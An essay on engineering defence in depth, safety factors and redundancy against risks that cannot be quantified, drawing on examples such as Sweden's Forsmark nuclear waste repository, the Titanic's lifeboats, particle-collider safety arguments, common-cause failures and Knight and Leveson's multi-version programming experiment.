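# Defence in depth and redundancy against catastrophic risks that cannot be quantified

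## What engineers do about dangers they cannot calculate

Defence in depth means putting several barriers in a series between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that if one fails the next still protects them. Redundancy means having more parts or measures than a job needs when all of them work. Engineers rely on both in reactors, ships and chemical plants, partly because nobody can foresee every way a complicated system will fail, let alone put a sound probability on each. More recently, philosophers and researchers who study global catastrophe have proposed the same tactics against pandemics, engineered organisms, advanced AI and human extinction, for which sound probabilities are even rarer.

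Sven Ove Hansson writes in *Safe Design* (2006) that some of the best examples of defence in depth come from nuclear waste, and he picks the repository that Sweden is now building for its spent fuel. At Forsmark, about 120 kilometres north of Stockholm, the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB) intends to bury some 6,000 canisters roughly 500 metres down in granite. Each canister has a cast-iron insert for strength and a copper shell, five centimetres thick, against corrosion. The canister is surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells as it takes up water, fills any gaps and lets almost no water past. According to SKB's *Disposal method and its barriers*, the rock is meant to isolate the waste from the surface, keep the chemistry around the canister stable and hold back whatever gets through the clay.

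Sweden began building its final repository for spent nuclear fuel in January 2025, and Dalton (2025), in *Sweden Begins Construction Of Final Repository For Spent Nuclear Fuel*, put the first burial about ten years off. Finland's government granted the world's first operating licence for such a repository in October 2026, but the operator must still pass a final inspection before it can start (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). So no such repository has an operating record from which to count failures, and the Swedish safety case has to cover a million years.

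Swedish rules cap the yearly risk of harm to a typical person in the most exposed group at one in a million. *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark* (Birgersson 2016), written for SKB, reports that the company's calculated risk stays below that cap for the whole period. Hansson claims that the full series of barriers goes beyond what such a calculation demands. The calculation, a probabilistic risk analysis, estimates how often a system will fail by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to failure. It might be wrong. If the copper failed for a reason that nobody had included in the calculation, the clay might still hold the radioactive material.

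Judging by SKB's own figures, Hansson seems to overstate the surplus. The company calculated what would happen if barriers were missing from the start in all 6,000 deposition holes. Without the clay, doses stay moderate because the copper resists corrosion well by itself. With the clay in place but a one-millimetre hole in every canister, the peak dose is about 30 times the dose corresponding to the legal limit, though still below natural background radiation. With large holes in the canisters and no working clay, it reaches about three times background. SKB concludes that it needs both canister and clay to satisfy the law. The failures of the two barriers are also linked, because the copper outlasts corrosion in every deposition hole only while the clay is intact. Over tens to hundreds of thousands of years, dilute groundwater could wash the clay out of about one deposition hole in a hundred,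 and Birgersson grants that one of the most exposed canisters might then corrode through.

Still, these are extreme assumptions, and Swedish law contains a weaker version of Hansson's point. The regulations of the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) require the repository to have several barriers so that, as far as possible, it remains safe despite a single deficiency in one of them. The rule sets no probability threshold, so an applicant cannot satisfy it just by arguing that the deficiency is very unlikely.

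Scientists have also disputed how fast copper corrodes. Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm detected hydrogen gas in experiments with copper in pure, oxygen-free water, and took it as a sign that copper corrodes there much faster than established chemistry allows. SKB ran its own experiments with the purest copper and found no hydrogen. It also calculated that, even if the researchers were right, the effect at Forsmark would be negligible compared with corrosion from sulphide in the groundwater. SKB is the applicant and has an interest in that answer. Energy Monitor reports that MKG, a Swedish environmental group, has cited the university's research in an appeal for further safety assessments.

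### Three ways of not knowing

Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, and of uncertainty when they are unknown or known too imprecisely. Hansson illustrates risk with a roulette table and uncertainty with a choice between two dinner parties. Almost every real decision involves uncertainty, and when engineers speak of risk they have usually chosen to simplify by treating a decent estimate of a probability as if it were a known value.

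What uncertainty does to a calculation is easiest to see in the formula. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define risk as expected cost. For a list of *n* outcomes with probabilities *p* and costs *c*, that is

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

The mildest problem is a probability *p* that engineers know poorly. Even after testing hundreds of samples of a steel, they may be unable to tell which of two standard statistical curves its strength follows. The two curves give similar probabilities for pieces of ordinary strength, but can give very different ones for the rare weak pieces that break.

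A harder case is a danger whose harm can be estimated but whose probability cannot. SKB's *Handling of future human actions in the safety assessment SR-Site* (2010) considers a drilling crew, centuries from now, in a society that has forgotten the repository at Forsmark. If the drill goes through a canister 300 years after closure, the crew receives up to 500 millisieverts an hour, and a family that later farms the contaminated soil could receive about 7 sieverts a year, thousands of times the ordinary background dose. SKB made deliberately cautious assumptions to get these figures. The probability of the drilling depends on what people will know and remember, which no science can forecast. Following the regulator's guidance, SKB therefore assesses the case separately and leaves it out of the risk total, so the reassuring result of the main calculation does not cover it. To make such drilling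 less likely, SKB chose a site without ore worth mining and a depth greater than anyone normally drills for water.

A risk calculation also omits any outcome that nobody has listed, and its result does not show the omission. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, calls such events "black swans", the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for events that are rare, hard to predict, of great impact and outside normal expectations. Nobody can give a current example, because naming an outcome would put it on the list. Hansson adds that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

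Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk from uncertainty, but they mention that some decision theorists think probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. On that view, an engineer without data should write down a best guess and calculate as usual. The drilling crew could do this, although no experience could show that the guess was good. To include the unlisted outcome, an engineer would have to add a term called "something else" and invent both its probability and its loss. That is possible, but it is hard to see how the total would be useful.

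### Four practices and a longer catalogue

Hansson picks out four practices that are common to many branches of engineering.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of enclosing or controlling it. An airship filled with helium instead of hydrogen needs no protection against the gas igniting, and its engineers don't have to estimate the chance of a spark.

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load it is expected to bear. A bridge with a factor of 2 should carry twice the heaviest traffic expected on it. A safety *margin* is a difference instead of a ratio, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a safety factor of 2 for parts under tension. Standard accounts of structural mechanics list five reasons for the extra strength: heavier loads than foreseen, worse materials, a faulty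 theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can help with the loads and the materials, but the other three are mistakes in the engineers' own understanding or work.

Negative feedback makes a system shut itself down when a device fails or the operator loses control. The classic example is the dead man's handle on a train, which stops the train if the driver falls asleep and lets go.

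The last practice is to arrange multiple independent barriers in sequence, first to prevent an accident, then to limit its consequences, and finally to rescue people. The *Titanic*'s hull was divided into sixteen watertight compartments so that the ship could stay afloat with a few of them flooded. Its owners trusted this early barrier so much that they provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board, and some 1,500 died.

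Engineers can use any of the four without knowing a probability, but the methods differ in what else engineers have to know. They can remove a hazard only if they have recognised it. An automatic shutdown needs a warning sign to trigger it, such as a released handle or rising steam pressure. A safety factor protects even against causes nobody has thought of, provided they add load or reduce strength. Barriers require the least knowledge of the cause, since a lifeboat is as useful after a fire as after a collision with an iceberg. This is presumably why Hansson singles out safety factors and barriers as protection against uncertainty as well as risk, and why those two have spread furthest outside engineering.

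Hansson says the list of four is incomplete because it omits, for example, training, maintenance and incident reporting. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Safety factors are a kind of safety reserve. "Safe fail" covers systems that remain safe when they stop working as intended, such as the dead man's handle and the electrical fuse. Procedural safeguards include audits, training and posted warnings. The later *Handbook of Safety Principles* (2018), by Möller, Hansson and colleagues, has five parts and a passage on what to do when the principles conflict.

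### Two pumps, a wall and an evacuation plan

*Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) defines barriers as physical or non-physical means of preventing, controlling or mitigating accidents, so a procedure or an inspection can count as one. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority goes further and counts a material that only protects another barrier or keeps the surrounding chemistry favourable.

Engineers distinguish between redundancy and diversity when they combine safety barriers. Suppose a tank holds a liquid that becomes dangerous if it overheats, and a pump keeps it cool. A second, identical pump provides redundancy, so if a bearing wears out in one, the other takes over. But a design flaw that both pumps share, or a power cut, could still stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the second pump is of another make and runs on diesel, the plant also has diversity, meaning that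 it performs the same function by different means. Neither the flaw nor the power cut is then likely to stop all cooling.

Both pumps still do the same job, and neither helps once the tank bursts. A containment wall around the tank does a different job by holding the spill, so one pump and a wall already make a small defence in depth. If the wall fails too, the neighbours need to get out in time and rebuild their lives afterwards. An evacuation plan is part of resilience, the ability to survive and recover after prevention has failed. Resilience and defence in depth can overlap. Hansson treats rescue services as the last barrier in the chain, which would place the evacuation plan inside defence in depth.

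How much these measures help depends on how independent the barriers are, meaning how little the failure of one changes the probability that another fails. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator for offshore industry, has a rule that no single fault or incident should be able to impair several important barriers at the same time. An inspector can apply this rule without statistics. The barriers at Forsmark are diverse, since copper, clay and granite work in quite different ways, but they are only partly independent because the copper depends on the clay.

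### From the trenches to human extinction

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from war. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces it in *Defense in Depth* to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug connected lines of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front would meet another line behind it. During the Second World War, the builders of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, set up "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have wrecked the reactor to save its crew. The phrase seems to have entered the nuclear field in 1958, for plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress, and it has been the central idea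 of American nuclear regulation ever since. In 2014 Jebari took safety factors and barriers from Hansson's work and applied them to black swans that could end humanity, with underground refuges as the main proposal. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) used the nuclear engineers' phrase for a scheme of three layers: prevention, response and resilience.

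Jebari says that each barrier should be sufficient on its own, that the failure of one should not cause another to fail, and that barriers should be as different from each other as possible. Even after decades of research, the Swedish repository does not fully meet the first two conditions. Yet its designers have advantages that people planning against extinction lack. They can put a sample canister under pressure until it collapses and compare the result with the load from the thickest ice sheet they think plausible. One company designs the canister and the clay and chooses the rock, and a regulator can withhold permission to dig. Jebari suggests that humanity's large numbers and wide spread over the Earth already act as a kind of safety factor. But an engineer's safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to its expected load, and there is no expected load for an event that nobody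 has imagined. It is therefore unclear how much of what engineers do still works when nobody can name the load, test the parts or take responsibility for the whole design.

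## Why a low calculated probability does not settle the matter

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a probabilistic risk analysis, the ship is extremely unlikely to sink. An economist calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved, and advises leaving them out because the money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer should still keep the lifeboats.

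The stated reason is that the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the outcome may be disastrous.

1. The price of 1,000 million dollars per life is only as good as the estimate that the ship will hardly ever sink.
2. That estimate may be wrong, and the analysts cannot correct it for mistakes they have not noticed.
3. If it is wrong and the ship sinks without lifeboats, most of the people on board will die.
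4. Lifeboats would save many of them, whatever the mistake turned out to be.
5. The boats cost little compared with such a loss.

Hansson does not state the last two steps, but the argument depends on them. More bulkheads of the same design would not satisfy step 4, because the mistake might be in the design. Step 5 would fail if the lifeboats cost as much as the ship.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on step 2. Suppose the boats cost 10 million dollars over the ship's life and would save 2,000 people if it sank. If the analysts calculated a cost of 1,000 million dollars per life saved, they must have put the chance of sinking at 5 in a million. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that they made a serious mistake, and that the ship has a 10 per cent chance of sinking if they did. The overall chance of sinking rises to about 1 in 1,000, and the cost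 per life saved falls to about 5 million dollars.

The *Titanic* is an obvious but inexact parallel. Four of its compartments could flood without danger, and the iceberg opened more than four. But nobody in 1912 had done a probabilistic risk analysis, and the lifeboat shortage was due in good part to old rules. The Board of Trade, which regulated British shipping, set the number of boats by tonnage, and its top class was "10,000 tons and over". The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry noted that when the Board wrote the rules, the largest emigrant steamer afloat was less than a third of the *Titanic*'s size. According to *Points in the Findings*, a 1912 newspaper summary, the *Titanic* was certified to carry 3,547 people but had lifeboat space for 1,167. Hansard (1912), the record of debates in Parliament, confirms that no rule required boats for everyone on board.

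Still, Rule 12 followed the economist's reasoning by letting a ship with efficient watertight compartments carry fewer additional boats. The inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* records that in 1911, a year before the disaster, the Board asked its advisers whether to exempt some ships from additional boats altogether. After the disaster, the inquiry found in *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* that the ship was "efficiently designed and constructed to meet the contingencies which she was intended to meet". Similarly, a calculation can be sound for the dangers it includes but leave others out. The inquiry recommended basing the number of boats on the number of people on board, independently of the ship's compartments, which meant abolishing Rule 12.

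The disaster also shows that step 4 has a limit, because a barrier can be in place and still not be fully used. Only 711 people survived, about 450 fewer than the boats could hold.

### Faults that no sample reveals

*Report of a Formal Investigation* (Mersey, 1912) attributes the Titanic's collision to excessive speed. Human error of this kind is one of the five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover. Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, but testing more pieces of steel will not reveal human error, a faulty theory or an unknown way of failing.

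Such defects occur even when the stakes are high and the people are competent. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, divide them into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat, so the fault lay in the physics of the day. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo knew the relevant physics but left one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model of the reactions. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. (Ord and colleagues call it the Mars Climate *Observer*, a small slip in a paper about slips.)

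Even loads and materials escape statistics when the question is about extremes. The two curves that engineers often cannot tell apart are, in Hansson's example, the gamma and the lognormal. Suppose the load on a floor averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 25, and an engineer fits both curves to those two figures. They agree well about ordinary loads:

| | Chance of a load above 125 tonnes | Chance of a load above 300 tonnes |
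|---|---|---|
| Gamma curve | 15.7 per cent | 1 in 39 million |
| Lognormal curve | 15.2 per cent | 1 in 440,000 |

The two curves give probabilities for a load above 300 tonnes that differ almost ninetyfold. Nearly all the measurements fall near the middle, where they constrain both curves. There are no measurements at 300 tonnes, so the probability there depends on which curve the engineer happened to choose, and both curves may be wrong.

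An engineer who builds the floor to carry 300 tonnes has a safety factor of 3 on either curve, but cannot tell which of the two failure probabilities applies. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats this as a reason to abandon the old idea of safety and use the probability of failure instead. It holds that a single value of the safety factor has no engineering meaning beyond marking the middle of a statistical distribution. That criticism is fair, but engineers would have to calculate the probability of failure from the tails of the same curves.

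### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues put the possibility of error into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument for its improbability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A risk analysis supplies only P(X|A). Anyone who has to decide something needs P(X).

Take a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose that one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw and that, if this one does, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. That gives

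P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Possible error accounts for 99.9 per cent of it. If the analysts refined their work and got the calculated risk down to one in a trillion, the total would hardly move, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

Correcting for possible error matters only when the calculated risk is very low. If the calculated risk is 10 per cent, the correction might raise it to only 10.001 per cent.

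To check whether one in a thousand was a fair guess for serious flaws, Ord and colleagues looked at fields where people count mistakes. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Medical publishing and drug dosing differ from risk analysis, and Ord and colleagues allow that the hard sciences may have lower error rates.

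The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, is a closer case. Some people feared that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. In 1999 physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, which is over a million times the risk they had calculated.

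The physicists' safety argument had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only live on a planet that has survived, so anyone who asks the question will find their own planet intact, however common such disasters are. The gap is good evidence that expert safety arguments can fail, but much weaker evidence of danger, because Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

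The least certain number in the formula is therefore the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it for particle colliders. If it is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total in the worked example drops to 2 in a billion, just above the report's figure.

They applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They knew of no argument that it was that low and asked for more analysis. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the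 safety case, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of a chain of reasoning, so the figure reflects the physics in the argument more than the chance that the argument is right. The collider has since run for years without harm, but we would expect that whether the probability of disaster was 10⁻⁴⁰ or one in a million.

Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings gives no probability, which makes it more persuasive. It arranges three arguments in sequence, as an engineer arranges barriers. First, several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have lodged in the Earth, which has survived. Third, if it were both stable and neutral, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the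 planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If one argument fails, the next still covers some of the same cases, provided that the arguments do not share a mistake.

### If error has a probability, why not include it?

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, will reply to Hansson that Ord and colleagues have shown how to correct a calculation for its own possible errors. The analyst guesses the missing terms, adds them in, and works out the cost per life saved as before. The unsinkable ship example did this with invented numbers, and the result favoured lifeboats.

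This seems logically right, since nobody has to give up expected values to defend the boats. In practice, though, the answer depends on the guessed probabilities. If the ship's chance of sinking, given a serious mistake in the analysis, is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the price per life goes back up from 5 million dollars to more than 300 million, and the economist wins the argument. There is no test the engineer could use to find out which guess is better.

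There is also a regress, because any estimate of how often arguments fail rests on another argument, which may also fail. Ord and colleagues accept this and apply it to their own paper. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure that the paper's method is mistaken, and that a report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, ends up with a probability of roughly one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Doubt about the method therefore weakens the correction without removing it, provided the method's guesses are not far too high.

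Structural engineers have accepted the Bayesian view in theory but kept other protections. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) explains that Bayesian methods should in principle take care of all uncertainties. But engineers still handle human error mainly through quality assurance, and the paper describes a useful link between that work and the probability calculations as "still far away". For dangers they have overlooked, engineers rely on robustness, which means that local damage, whatever its cause, should not bring down the whole building. Vrouwenvelder thinks that completely unknown dangers are very rare and that forgotten, neglected or underestimated ones matter more. Engineers could also guess at the first damage and its probability, then calculate how much robustness is worth buying. They could start from a broken column, for example, without listing everything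 that might break it.

### Baum's defence of rough numbers

Baum (2015) makes a different criticism in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, arguing that completely unquantifiable threats are rare because a threat qualifies only if there is no information at all about its size or probability. Baum is responding to researchers who recommend resilience for such threats because they believe risk analysis cannot cope with them, and finds the two approaches about equally suitable.

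Baum's first example is Venice during the Black Death. The Venetians knew nothing of bacteria, but they could see that something was spreading and killing many people. They quarantined incoming ships, which Baum counts as both risk management and resilience. The other examples are superintelligent AI and extraterrestrials much more powerful than humanity. Their risks are harder to quantify, but AI still seems the more probable threat because people are working on it. Baum says resilience would achieve little against either, since people could do hardly anything to withstand such a superior power. It would be better to reduce the probability that the threat appears.

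Baum (2018) returned to the disagreement in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, discussing this view alongside Jebari's case for refuges. Baum argues that risk analysis can handle imprecise numbers, and that it should usually be possible to judge at least whether a measure lowers or raises the risk. Someone who thinks only about resilience may also miss good chances to prevent the catastrophe.

Very little of this counts against keeping the lifeboats, because Baum sets such a low bar for what counts as quantification. Knowing that lifeboats reduce the risk, or that AI is a likelier threat than extraterrestrials, helps to rank options, but it does not provide the price per life that the economist used to justify removing the boats. The Venetian example even supports Hansson, since quarantine protected people from a disease whose cause they did not understand.

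The examples of AI and extraterrestrials raise a stronger objection, though to step 4 of the argument. A lifeboat helps after almost any kind of shipwreck because the sea does not respond to it. An intelligent opponent might respond to the last barrier, so we cannot rely on that barrier to work regardless of the cause. For such a threat, even rough knowledge of the cause matters a great deal, and Baum is right that resilience is no substitute for it.

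### Precaution at any price

A possible mistake in the analysis can be reason enough to keep the lifeboats without justifying every precaution. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster. The two possibilities cancel out, so they give no reason to avoid dropping the pencil.

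That deals with the pencil example, but not with dangers for which somebody can describe a mechanism, however far-fetched, and then claim enormous stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, whoever names the largest catastrophe can demand almost any sacrifice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings about AI seriously, sets the problem aside because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This may be a good answer for AI, but it doesn't solve the general problem.

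The size of the loss provides a better limit. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths and deserves some attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not. Hansson's argument also does not support unlimited spending, because it depends on lifeboats costing little compared with the loss of a ship full of people. But Hansson gives no figure at which the engineer should stop, so deciding how much to spend requires another rule.

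A safety factor sets the point at which people can consider themselves safe enough and attend to other things. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) compare it with the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would leave too little time for slow reactions, and four would add safety that drivers do not need.

A safety factor can also give too little protection. Clausen and Cantwell imagine a chemical that blinds rats, with no effect observed at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Toxicologists commonly divide such a dose by 10 to allow for differences between species, and would treat anything below 0.4 milligrams per kilogram as safe for humans. A statistical analysis of the same imaginary data puts the highest harmless dose for humans between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams per kilogram, and the lower end of that range is well under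 the "safe" dose. So a safety factor is not automatically the more cautious method, and an engineer or toxicologist with good data should check the factor against them.

### Using both

*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly good for setting priorities and estimating how much a safety measure achieves. In most applications, however, it cannot give an objective probability of failure, and engineers still need safety factors for dangers whose probability they cannot meaningfully estimate. On the unsinkable ship, the analysis could help the engineer choose between stronger bulkheads and better fire doors, but it could not justify sailing without lifeboats.

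European building codes combine safety margins with calculated probabilities. Engineers multiply the expected loads by one set of factors, divide the strength of the materials by another, and check that the structure still holds. According to Vrouwenvelder, code writers have partly calibrated these factors to target probabilities of failure. The standard target is about 7 in 100,000 over a working life of 50 years. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, describe the same combination in the new edition of the codes.

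Calibrating safety factors to calculated probabilities makes them easier to justify, but it may also remove protection that nobody knew was there. Clausen and Cantwell point out that some safety factors have changed gradually over a long time, presumably in response to accidents and new research, and that the reasons for their present values are sometimes lost. Part of the extra strength may guard against mistaken theories and human error, which the probability model leaves out.

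## Redundancy and the assumption that failures are independent

A safety factor gives one part more strength than it should need, while redundancy adds another part. In theory, redundancy seems a far more efficient way to reduce risk. If two pumps each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. A third such pump lowers that to one in a billion.

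In general, if barriers fail with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and their failures are independent, then

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If failures are assumed to be independent, even poor barriers look reliable when there are many of them. On that assumption, ten barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times.

Some systems need more than one working component. A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines (Downer 2009, *When Failure is an Option*), but one working computer out of three may not be enough. Unlike a pump that has stopped, a computer that produces a wrong number looks just like one that produces a right number, so engineers install three and accept the majority result. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed majority voting in 1956 as a way to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes.

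A system that needs *k* of its *n* components fails when more than *n* − *k* of them fail. For three computers of which two must be right, each failing independently with probability *p*, that gives

P(system fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two computers can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. If *p* is one in a thousand, the result is about 3 in a million, three times the figure for two pumps when either one is enough. For a system that needs *k* of its *n* components to work, engineers add up the terms C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every number of failures *j* above *n* − *k*, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* components out of *n*. Voting helps only if each computer is right more than half the time. If each is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

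The value of *p* for a spare part also depends on how often somebody checks it. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) criticised the rudder control of the Boeing 737, which relied mainly on one slide and kept a second in reserve. The reserve slide could fail unnoticed, and the aircraft might then fly for long periods without a backup.

### When a tenth of the failures are shared

All these figures assume independence. The simplest correction for common-cause failures is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those it suffers alone and those that strike every copy at once, such as a power cut. The Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction. Two pumps then fail together with probability

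P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both pumps fail, and the second is the probability that they fail separately. If each pump fails one time in a thousand and a tenth of its failures are shared, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is less than 10⁻⁶.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
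|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

The second pump is still well worth having, since it makes a total failure about ten times less likely, but the third adds almost no further protection. The owner would do better to spend the money on reducing β, for instance by running one of the pumps on diesel. If that cut the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth, both pumps would fail together only about once in 91,000 occasions.

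Maintenance can create shared failures too. Downer describes a Lockheed airliner on which several engines failed during one flight because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine. This is a simple way to lower β.

The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause always defeats every copy, however many there are. Engineers also have to estimate β from past failures, which can only include causes that have already occurred.

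### What ten barriers guarantee

Suppose that nobody can estimate β, or any other measure of dependence. One version of the multiplication rule still holds, because it assumes nothing about independence:

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 has) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 have) × …

If the barriers are independent, these conditional probabilities are simply p₂, p₃ and so on. In the worst case they are all 1, which means that whatever defeats the strongest barrier defeats the others as well. The barriers cannot all fail together more often than any one of them fails, so

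P(all fail) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, … pₙ

Without assuming independence, we can say only that ten barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together at most one time in ten, the same limit as for a single barrier. If their failures were independent, the chance would be one in ten billion, which is a billion times lower.

The bound gives the worst case, and the actual joint probability may be lower. At the other extreme, the barriers might have such different weaknesses that no event could defeat them all, and the joint probability would be zero. Most real cases presumably lie in between. If the first of ten barriers fails one time in ten, and each later one has an even chance of failing once those before it have failed, all ten fail together about once in 5,000 cases. That is about two million times as often as if each failed independently one time in ten, but still about five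 hundred times less often than a single barrier fails. Adding barriers can therefore be sensible even when their failures are linked and multiplying their individual failure probabilities would understate the risk.

An unforeseen hazard may be especially likely to defeat several barriers at once. Engineers make barriers independent by asking what could defeat two of them together and then moving, shielding or redesigning one, but they can do this only for causes they have thought of. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple engine failure as an instrument fault. The aircraft had flown into ash from a nearby volcano, a hazard nobody had considered, and the ash clogged every engine. The engines restarted only after the plane had sunk below the ash cloud,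 and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

Four engines are excellent protection against a worn bearing, because bearings wear out in one engine at a time. But once volcanic ash had stopped one engine, the other three were almost certain to fail too. The safety case for the Fukushima nuclear plant similarly relied on the mistaken assumption that its backup generators would fail independently. An unforeseen cause won't always defeat every barrier, but engineers who have separated their barriers against a list of known causes have no evidence about how the barriers will behave under one that is not on the list.

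### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Identical copies share any fault in their design. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because each had produced a number too large for it to handle. The rocket then broke up with four satellites on board.

The usual remedy is diversity in the design. In software, one form is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority output. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping teams apart would restrict conversations between software and system engineers, which are important for catching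 mistakes in the requirements.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program, without discussing it with each other, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results for an input differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

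Six of the students' versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

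Many of the shared mistakes involved geometry. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked only one of these angles. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those. On this fault, the pair was therefore no better than the more reliable version alone, which is the worst case the bound allows. If the two had failed independently at those rates, the chance of even one joint failure in the million inputs would have been less than 1 per cent.

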